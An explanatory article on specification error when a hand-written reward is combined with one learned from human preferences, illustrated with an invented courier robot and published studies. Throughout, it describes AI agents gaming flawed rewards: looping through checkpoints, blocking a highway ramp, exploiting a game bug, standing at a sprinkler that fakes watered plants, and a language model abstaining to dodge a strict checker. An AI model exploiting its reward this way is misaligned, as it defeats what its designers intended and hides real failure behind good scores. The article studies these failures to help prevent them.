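# Combining a hand-written reward with rewards learned from human preferences: how specification error arises, spreads and is corrected

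## The designed reward, the learned reward and the true objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to decide what earns it. The rules of a board game define success, but no rulebook does so for driving a car, tidying a room or answering a question. For these tasks, a designer can write a reward formula by hand, or people can compare examples of behaviour and a statistical model can turn their comparisons into a formula. Many systems use both. Each formula only approximates what people want, and the two tend to go wrong in different places, so combining them can cancel errors or compound them.

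The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory: the sequence of situations the agent met, actions it took and rewards it received. The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it, often with later rewards discounted:

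$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1; with $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories a policy can produce. Maximizing immediate reward instead works poorly because, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, each action also affects later situations. For example, a delivery robot that considered only the next minute's reward would never use battery charge to leave its dock.

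### Three rewards for one task

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the task, written as a reward function that nobody can observe directly. This assumes that such a function exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) considers a designer's preferences over prospects, which are an agent's possible histories and gambles between them. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce those preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. Four come from classical utility theory: the designer can rank any two prospects; the ranking contains no cycles; mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a choice does not reverse it; and some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is as good as the middle one. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength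 of preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step. A designer who finds two values incomparable, as some philosophers say of justice and mercy, breaks the first axiom. Researchers who combine rewards generally assume the axioms hold and study how far a given formula is from the true reward.

A designed reward is a reward function written by hand to approximate the true objective. Papers also call it a proxy, prior or baseline reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025) gives a simple example for a car that has to drive round obstacles to a goal, with 10 points close to the goal, minus 1 close to an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. It omits speed, comfort and the law. A learned reward is a function fitted to human comparisons of behaviour, usually called a preference model or reward model when used for language models. Either can contain specification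 error, a difference from the true objective that can change which behaviour ranks highest.

### A courier robot with four routes

In this invented example, a courier robot has to carry a parcel across a park within twelve minutes. Its designer gives it 4 points each time it passes a checkpoint, takes off 1 point per minute, and gives a flat −10 to any trip that ends in water. The pavement route passes three checkpoints in six minutes and scores 12 − 6 = 6. Cutting across the lawn passes the same three in four minutes and scores 12 − 4 = 8. A robot that circles one checkpoint every two minutes passes it six times in the twelve minutes and scores 24 − 12 = 12 without delivering the parcel.

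| Route | What happens | True objective | Designed reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | Parcel arrives, nothing damaged | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| B, lawn | Parcel arrives sooner, grass ruined | 4 | 8 | −3 |
| C, checkpoint loop | No delivery | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| D, pond | Robot and parcel lost | −10 | −10 | 5 |

Each value is the return for a whole trip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mentions a racing agent that loops through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. Route C copies this failure. The learned column uses a reward learned only from people's comparisons of A with B.

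The same paper supplies a test for whether a reward is misspecified. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the policy that is best under the reward in use, $\hat r$. The reward in use is misspecified if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r),$$

that is, if the policy that is best by the reward in use earns less true return than the best attainable policy. The designed reward fails. Its best route is C, with a true return of 0 where 10 was available. Moving from A to C doubles the designed return and wipes out the true one, a pattern that researchers call reward hacking. The learned reward fails by more, since its best route is D, with a true return of −10.

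The test compares policies, not reward values. Doubling every entry in the true column would change every value except the loop's 0, but the doubled reward would pass because A would still be the best route. The result also depends on the environment. If the pond were fenced off, A would be the best route under the learned reward, which would then pass unchanged. The designed reward would pass only after two changes to the park. With the loop closed, its best route would be B, which is still 6 points short of A in the true column. Its best route would be the pavement only if the lawn were fenced off as well.

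This test requires the true reward, so nobody can run it outside an experiment. Researchers therefore choose a task whose reward they know, hide that reward from the agent, and use it to answer comparison questions and score the final policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe such simulated labels as standard practice. The results show how a method performs when the labels follow the assumed formula, but real people's labels may not follow it.

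### From comparisons to a reward

The formula in question is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ depend only on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))}}$$

This is the logistic function. Equal returns give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 about 88 per cent, and a gap of 6 about 99.8 per cent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out one justification in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They suppose that a judge perceives the value of each option plus a random error and picks whichever seems larger. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula.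 Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula with chess Elo ratings, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the reward function, a computer adjusts it until the probabilities the formula gives agree as well as possible with the choices people made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. People usually compare short clips of movement when the reward is for a robot, and two answers to the same prompt when it is for a language model, where the fitted reward function gives each answer a score.

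Suppose that people compared A with B 400 times and chose A 399 times. The gap that best explains those choices is the natural logarithm of 399, or 5.99, which is close to the true gap of 10 − 4 = 6. If all 400 choices had gone to A, a gap of 10 would have fitted better than 6, and a gap of 20 better still, so the data would have revealed the order of the routes but not how far apart they are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noiseless comparisons reveal only rankings, while comparisons with logistic noise also reveal magnitudes. They add that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed shape.

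A gap of 6 fits the pairs (3, −3), (10, 4) and (103, 97) equally well. Adding any constant $c$ to both returns leaves their difference unchanged, so comparisons of this kind cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues called this position "underdetermined" and therefore shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. The table follows the same convention for the two routes that people compared. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once somebody fixes the value of one reference action, but that value has to come from outside the comparisons.

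Skalse and colleagues prove that when people compare complete trajectories, even unlimited data cannot determine a constant added to every return, or the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. The missing constant does not change which policy is best, so it does not affect an agent that trains on the learned reward alone. It starts to matter when a rule depends on whether the learned reward is above zero.

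Comparing clips of equal length causes a more serious problem, because the preferences then can't determine a constant added to the reward for each step. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider a grid world that costs the agent 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the −1 to +1 adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length and leaves every preference probability unchanged, yet the best policy now avoids the goal for as long as possible. In the courier example, adding 2 points per minute to the true reward raises the six-minute pavement route from 10 to 22 and the twelve-minute loop from 0 to 24, so the loop now scores higher. The problem doesn't arise in tasks where every trajectory has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often impose a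 fixed length. Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, comparisons among fragments of every length, including the empty fragment, would also determine the constant, since an empty fragment has a return of 0. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' study watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and were not asked to compare a clip with an empty fragment.

Adding a constant cannot correct the learned values for C and D. Adding 7 to every learned value gives A and B their true values of 10 and 4, but it puts the loop at 7 and the pond at 12. Nobody compared those two routes with any others, so the fitted function computes their values from features they share with the routes people did see. The pond, flat and grey on camera, may look more like pavement than torn grass. This extrapolation would occur even if every label were right, and labelling mistakes are a further source of error.

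### Why designers keep a hand-written reward

If comparisons capture what people want, a designer might drop the hand-written formula and learn the whole reward from them. The usual objection is that collecting human judgments takes too much time or money. Christiano and colleagues turned to learned rewards because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. Their method sharply reduced the human time needed. On simulated robot tasks, they used 700 comparisons from human raters, who took 3 to 5 seconds on average for each, or roughly an hour in total at most. But those raters were contractors judging short clips after reading a description of one or two sentences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose test problems include insulin dosing and lockdown policy, used simulated labels because collecting enough comparisons from experts would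 have been prohibitively expensive.

A rough hand-written formula also helps to get learning started. An untrained robot arm flails, and a reward model learns very little from a person's choice between two clips of flailing. Cao and colleagues argue that a hand-written reward steers the arm towards the object early on, which also gives people behaviour they can judge. In one of their experiments, an arm had to pick up a block and carry it to a target. The hand-written part of the reward only penalised the distance between hand and block, and did not include the target. Policies trained in simulation with this formula and a learned part succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on a physical arm after 600,000 training steps, and in 95 per cent after 800,000. Policies trained with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, succeeded in none of the trials at either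 stage.

The labels in that experiment came from the known task reward, so it measures the speed of learning, not the quality of human judgement. In a smaller trial, five volunteers answered 400 queries about a simulated arm opening a window, and the combination again learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. This trial covered a single task, and the volunteers could see each clip's cumulative reward as a hint, so it provides limited evidence about unaided human judgement.

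The courier example shows another use for the formula, which can penalize water in one line of code. On route D, the designed reward is exactly right and the learned reward has its largest error. Learning this from comparisons would require showing someone a trip into the pond. On routes A and B, the designed reward wrongly scores the lawn higher and people's comparisons correct it, but both rewards are wrong about the loop.

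An agent trains on a single combined reward, and there are four main ways to produce it from the designed and learned rewards. A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a fixed factor and adds the results. A gate gives one reward only if another condition holds, for example checkpoint points only for trips whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. A learned correction keeps the designed reward and adds a function fitted so that the total matches people's comparisons. Joint evidence treats the designer's formula and the comparisons as imperfect evidence of the true objective, and infers which reward functions could plausibly explain both.

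## Where hand-written rewards go wrong

Which of the four methods suits a task depends partly on what is wrong with the designed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort designers' errors into three types. A misweighted reward contains the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity from the intended one, such as speed instead of travel time. A reward with an error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

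Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each and scored the resulting policies with a reward they treated as true. Five of the nine produced policies with low true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope. Nine cases are too few to say which type is worst, but they show that a flawed reward does not always do harm. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, one designed reward gave a plane credit for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they scored more because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

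Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method on three of the other tasks from this line of work: lockdown policy, insulin dosing and traffic control. Their fourth task, watering tomatoes, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection by Leike and colleagues.

### Missing considerations and wrong weights

A consideration that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the agent loses no reward by sacrificing it. The courier's designed reward has no term for grass, so the robot will cross the lawn to save two minutes.

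In the lockdown task, the agent sets the severity of social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The designed reward balances infections against the economic harm of restrictions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that it omits political cost, which the true reward includes. Pan and colleagues found that a larger network brought in restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy does very well under the designed reward, but Pan and colleagues point out that it may provoke unrest because the restrictions begin before the public can see any sign of an outbreak. Hatgis-Kessell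 and colleagues describe a cruder result, a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as an ontological error, though one could equally call it a misweighting with a weight of zero. Under either label, adjusting the weights on the existing terms cannot reliably fix the policy, because none of those terms distinguishes a lockdown with a high political cost from one with a low political cost.

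The insulin task shows that the same reward formula can be right for one person and wrong for another. An agent doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat a standard measure of health risk as the true reward, and the cost of insulin and hospital visits as the designed one. An agent trained on cost saves money but harms the patient's health. Pan and colleagues reversed the two rewards, treating cost as the true one for a patient who could not afford the safest treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Either formula can be called misspecified only after someone decides whose objective counts.

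The cost-based reward is also unusual in that it is too low for good behaviour, because the policies that are best for the patient are expensive. A designed reward that favours the checkpoint loop has the more common fault of being too high for bad behaviour. A method that only lowers rewards would not be enough to correct the cost-based reward.

Wrong weights often do less damage than missing terms, because many weights can produce the same best policy. Suppose the courier's designer notices the ruined lawn and subtracts $g$ points for it. The lawn route now scores $8 - g$, which is below the pavement's 6 for any $g$ above 2. A penalty of 8 would reproduce the true gap of 6 points between the routes, but a penalty of 3 ranks them the same way. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, too small a penalty on acceleration did not lower the true reward, but too small a penalty on lane changes did.

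Hand-written rewards have much less room for error in tasks where disasters are rare. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of a trip in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination, and of a trip in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip that ended in a crash the higher return.

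Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per collision for driving to score the same as staying parked. In the simplest case, a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $c$ points in a collision. Driving then breaks even with parking at one collision every $c$ kilometres, so a designer who picks a penalty of 100 because it looks large has accepted a crash every 100 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

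These figures describe research papers available by 2021, not cars on the road. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, where a crash matters less, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A small penalty can also help training, because with a large one, an agent that cannot yet drive may do best by not moving, and so never learn. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

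### Measurements that stand in for the goal

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few autonomous cars that have to join a highway among simulated human drivers. People want short commutes, but the designed reward is the mean speed of all the vehicles. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose such a measure by picturing typical behaviour and finding a quantity that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They found that higher mean speeds went with shorter commutes when the cars on the road followed a common model of human driving.

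An agent in training is not limited to typical driving. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges and everyone slows to 25, the mean speed is 25. If it stops on the ramp and the others stay at 30, the mean is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27, although its passengers never arrive. In Pan and colleagues' simulator, small networks learned to merge with a slight disturbance to the traffic, and larger ones learned to block the ramp.

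The correlation that made mean speed look suitable didn't reveal this problem, because human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable stand-in as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions a chosen policy produces. Under that definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the policy rarely or never reaches.

Mean speed is measured accurately but is the wrong thing to reward, whereas in the tomato task the measurement itself is wrong. The agent has 100 moves on a small grid to water every plant, and the designed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. One square contains a sprinkler, and every tomato looks watered to an agent standing there. The true reward for standing there is zero. Changing the weight doesn't help, since doubling the points for a watered tomato also doubles the points for standing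 at the sprinkler. Human comparisons could correct the error, but only if the people making them can see the actual plants, because anyone who watches through the agent's camera will make the same mistake.

A version of this problem also arises in language-model training, where the designed reward is often a program that checks answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists such programs beside human and AI labels as sources of imperfect reward. The survey calls a reward misspecified whenever the reward fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference, which is stricter than testing only whether the best policy is right. A courier reward that ranked the pavement first but the loop above the lawn would get the best route right and still fail the survey's test.

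The stricter test matters when the best behaviour is out of reach, as when a model does not know the answer to a question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with web pages supplied as references. Their reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". To judge correctness, they tried a simple rule-based checker and, separately, a second language model that compared the answer with a reference. They also tried a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know". Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table gives percentages of questions, some calculated from the other figures.

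| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Three values, model-based checker | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| Three values, rule-based checker | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 | −3.6 |
| Two values | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |

With the rule-based checker, the model stopped answering almost entirely. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the model-based checker's better grasp of partly correct answers and context. Some arithmetic shows how a checker that misses correct answers could cause the collapse. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $q$ and the checker recognises a correct answer with probability $s$. The average reward for answering is then

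$$qs - (1 - qs) = 2qs - 1,$$

while "I don't know" always earns 0. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.6 on average from a perfect checker. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, perhaps because the wording differs from the reference, the average falls to −0.2 and the model does better by abstaining.

The two-valued reward caused the opposite failure. A model that didn't know the answer lost no reward by guessing, so it almost never abstained. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, the model abstained on 33.7 per cent of the questions instead of 24.0 per cent, and its truthfulness fell from 37.2 to 34.7.

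The comparison of checkers covers one benchmark. A language model also judged the final answers, which might favour a model trained with a language-model checker. Two other judge models gave the successful version similar truthfulness scores, 35.6 and 39.7. The choice of judge seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, though more careful rules might have closed part of it.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

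Designers usually revise a reward after first writing it. The most faithful reward for many tasks is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an agent that has never succeeded receives only zeros and learns nothing from them. Booth and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that an expert usually responds by writing a formula that gives feedback at every step, then repeatedly training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the formula. In the driving review, Knox and colleagues learned how the reward was designed for eight papers, and all eight teams had tuned the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

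Tuning removes the failures the designer sees. Perhaps that is why Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But a formula tuned in one setting may fail in another. Suppose the designer of the courier robot settles on a grass penalty of 3, which keeps it off the lawn in a park where crossing saves two minutes. In a larger park where crossing saves five, the robot cuts across the grass again because it gains 5 points and loses only 3.

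The setting includes the learning method as well as the place. Booth and colleagues trained agents on many candidate rewards while varying the discount factor, the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy) and the training algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how well the resulting policies did on the task's own measure of success. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across training set-ups, so the top reward with one algorithm might do poorly with another. Longer training may have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the agent for longer after choosing the final formula than they did while testing the candidates. If so, nobody has checked the reward against the policy it eventually produces.

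Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards in a controlled study and again found formulas that fitted one learning set-up too closely. They also report a more basic mistake: experts typically judged each situation and action separately, whereas the agent maximizes the total reward over a whole trajectory. In the courier's designed reward, adding 4 points for a checkpoint and subtracting 1 for each minute are both sensible on their own, but together they let a robot gain 2 points from every two-minute lap back to the same checkpoint.

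These studies date from 2021 and 2023, and practice may have changed. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) still write that experts commonly work by trial and error, but they cite these two studies for this and report no new survey. They propose a more orderly process, in which the designer first asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for each objective and drops those that only repeat the effects of others. Finally, a person compares invented trips, and each answer rules out the weights that are inconsistent with it.

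The process directly addresses weighting errors, but the measurements can still misrepresent what the designer cares about. In one example, Shi and Knox use peak acceleration or jerk to represent collisions. A car that brakes violently to avoid a pedestrian would score badly. They recognise that agents can exploit such stand-ins and suggest using several at once, so that an agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. Whether a given set achieves this depends on the task.

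### Guidance terms

Many designers add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers did this, and thought that two more arguably did. The added rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Each is sensible on most journeys, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the goal, or discussed any guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged. Only one discussed the drawbacks. Its researchers wrote that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward held them to the middle of the track.

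Guidance of one particular form is safe in this respect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at every step without changing which policy is best. Here $s_t$ is the agent's situation at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$, called the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each situation. A natural choice for a robot is minus the distance to its goal, so that the potential rises as the robot gets closer.

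The proof consists of adding up the guidance over a trip of $T$ steps, discounted like any other reward:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trip can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same term remains for a trip that never ends if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the guidance adds the same amount to the return of every policy and does not change how the policies rank.

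A plain bonus for progress lacks this cancellation. Suppose a robot starts three steps from its goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One designer gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and deducts nothing for a step away. Another uses the potential-based term, with the potential equal to minus the number of steps remaining. Moving from three steps away to two then scores 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and moving back scores 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. The table gives the total discounted guidance for a robot that goes straight to the goal and for one that moves back and forth between those two positions forever.

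| Behaviour | Plain progress bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 |
| Back and forth forever | 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26 | 1.2 − 0.63 + 0.972 − … = 3 |

With the plain bonus, shuttling earns almost twice as much as arriving. A reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed 3.15 points to outweigh the difference. If it were 3, the robot would never arrive. The potential-based term gives both behaviours exactly 3 points, so the choice between them depends only on the rest of the reward.

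The guarantee applies to the designer's original reward, before the guidance is added, and that reward may be wrong. Suppose the courier's designer replaces the checkpoint points with a potential that rises along the way to the destination and is zero at the start and at every ending. Without discounting, this guidance adds up to zero over any complete trip, leaving only the time penalty and the flat −10 for the pond. The loop's score drops from 12 to −12, making it the worst route. The pavement scores −6 and the lawn −4, so the robot delivers the parcel but still crosses the lawn and ruins the grass.

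## How optimisation turns a small error into unwanted behaviour

A designer usually checks a reward against behaviour that already occurs. Suppose the courier's designer has recordings of trips along the pavement, across the lawn and into the pond. The designed returns are 6, 8 and −10, and the true returns are 10, 4 and −10. The two sets have a correlation of about 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together. Adding the checkpoint loop, with a designed return of 12 and a true return of 0, lowers the correlation to about 0.72, but an agent that maximizes the designed return always picks the loop.

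Most of the agreement comes from the pond, which scores far lower than the other three routes under both rewards. Over those three routes, the correlation is −0.95. The designed reward separates a disaster from an ordinary trip, but it ranks the ordinary trips in exactly the wrong order.

This also means that the fault may not show until training is well under way. A robot that learns to take the pavement instead of driving into the pond gains 16 points of designed return and 20 of true return. Switching from the pavement to the lawn adds 2 points of designed return but loses 6 of true return, and switching from the lawn to the loop adds 4 points of designed return but loses 4 of true return. A designer who stopped watching after the first improvement would conclude that the reward worked.

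### Policies ranked in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The pavement and lawn routes are such a pair. Neither policy has to be the best one, because training often ends at some other policy and takes a path nobody can predict. If no such pair exists, raising the return under one reward never lowers it under the other.

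Hardly any imperfect reward meets that standard. Skalse and colleagues consider all the policies available in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. They prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

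The condition is so strict because policies can include random choices. Suppose the designer repairs the courier's reward so that the pavement scores 10, the lawn 9, the loop 0 and the pond −10. The four routes are now in the right order, and only the lawn has the wrong value. But a robot could pick its route at random, taking the pavement with probability 0.825 and the pond with probability 0.175. This gamble averages 6.5 under both rewards, so the repaired reward ranks the lawn above it, at 9, while the true reward ranks the lawn below it, at 4. A similar gamble exists whenever two rewards place a policy at different points on the scale between the best and the worst. To remove every such disagreement, a repair must reproduce the true reward up to its units and zero point. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can remember an earlier random choice, and a geometric one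 for policies that depend only on the present situation.

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some imperfect rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward of 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward for the attic alone can reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any one detail that remains.

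The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but training may not reach it. A learning algorithm is unlikely to move to the lawn from a gamble that includes the pond, and stop there. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. For someone combining two rewards, the result mainly means that the sum of a designed reward and a learned one will almost never be safe to maximize without limit. The practical risk depends on which reversals an agent reaches and how much harm they do.

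### Objectives that leave something out

The harm can be unlimited when the reward omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a set of attributes that people want more of, and gives the agent an objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. In the paper's example, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

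The table follows this example from a starting point chosen for illustration, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimisation helps, because revenue and engagement start so low that giving up a little diversity increases both a lot. But the last step raises the rewarded sum by 0.14 and lowers the true sum by 1.86.

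Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of that attribute to gain a little of a rewarded one. Their main theorem shows that an agent that pushes the rewarded objective to its limit eventually drives utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires the feasible states at or above any given utility to form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses.

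The theorem does not apply to the courier's lawn, which fails its assumptions because the robot can ruin the grass only once and the loss stops at 6 points. The conclusion also concerns only the limit of optimisation, so it does not show when the decline will begin. In the table, the decline begins halfway through.

Holding the omitted attributes constant would prevent the decline, but an agent can hardly protect many attributes that nobody has written down. Designers can instead revise the objective as the world changes. At the start of the table, rewarding revenue and engagement is right because they add the most value for the resources they use. At the midway point, all four attributes are equally worthwhile, so the designers should stop the system or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome if the agent wastes no resources and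 changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent can waste resources freely, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested in 2022 whether agents that optimise better do more damage with the same faulty reward. For the nine rewards in their four simulated tasks, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more designed reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, there was a threshold network size at which the designed reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped sharply. The blocked highway ramp appeared at one of these thresholds. In the fifth case, the insulin task, the true reward declined gradually.

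Network size is a rough measure of ability, so Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the agent could control its actions, how well it could observe its surroundings and how long it trained. In the traffic task, rounding the cars' accelerations less coarsely left the designed reward roughly constant but lowered the true one. In the lockdown task, more testing for infection gave the agent better information, but the designed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, the designed reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, but varying network size alone had not caused the true reward to drop. With longer training, the true reward first rose along with the designed one and then fell, so a test at one level of training can miss a problem that appears with more training.

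They also measured the correlation between designed and true returns over 30 trajectories, once for a policy less than 1 per cent of the way through training and once for the policy with the highest designed reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high. Of the settings they checked, only the traffic task with mean speed as its reward had a negative correlation. Reward hacking occurred in other settings too, although it was absent for the pairs of designed and true rewards with the highest correlations and worst for those with negative correlations.

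Sudden drops are hard to predict from earlier results, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect them. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a policy that people had judged acceptable. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but 45.2 per cent on the lockdown task. Another scored 88.1 per cent on the lockdown task but 57.1 per cent on a different traffic task.

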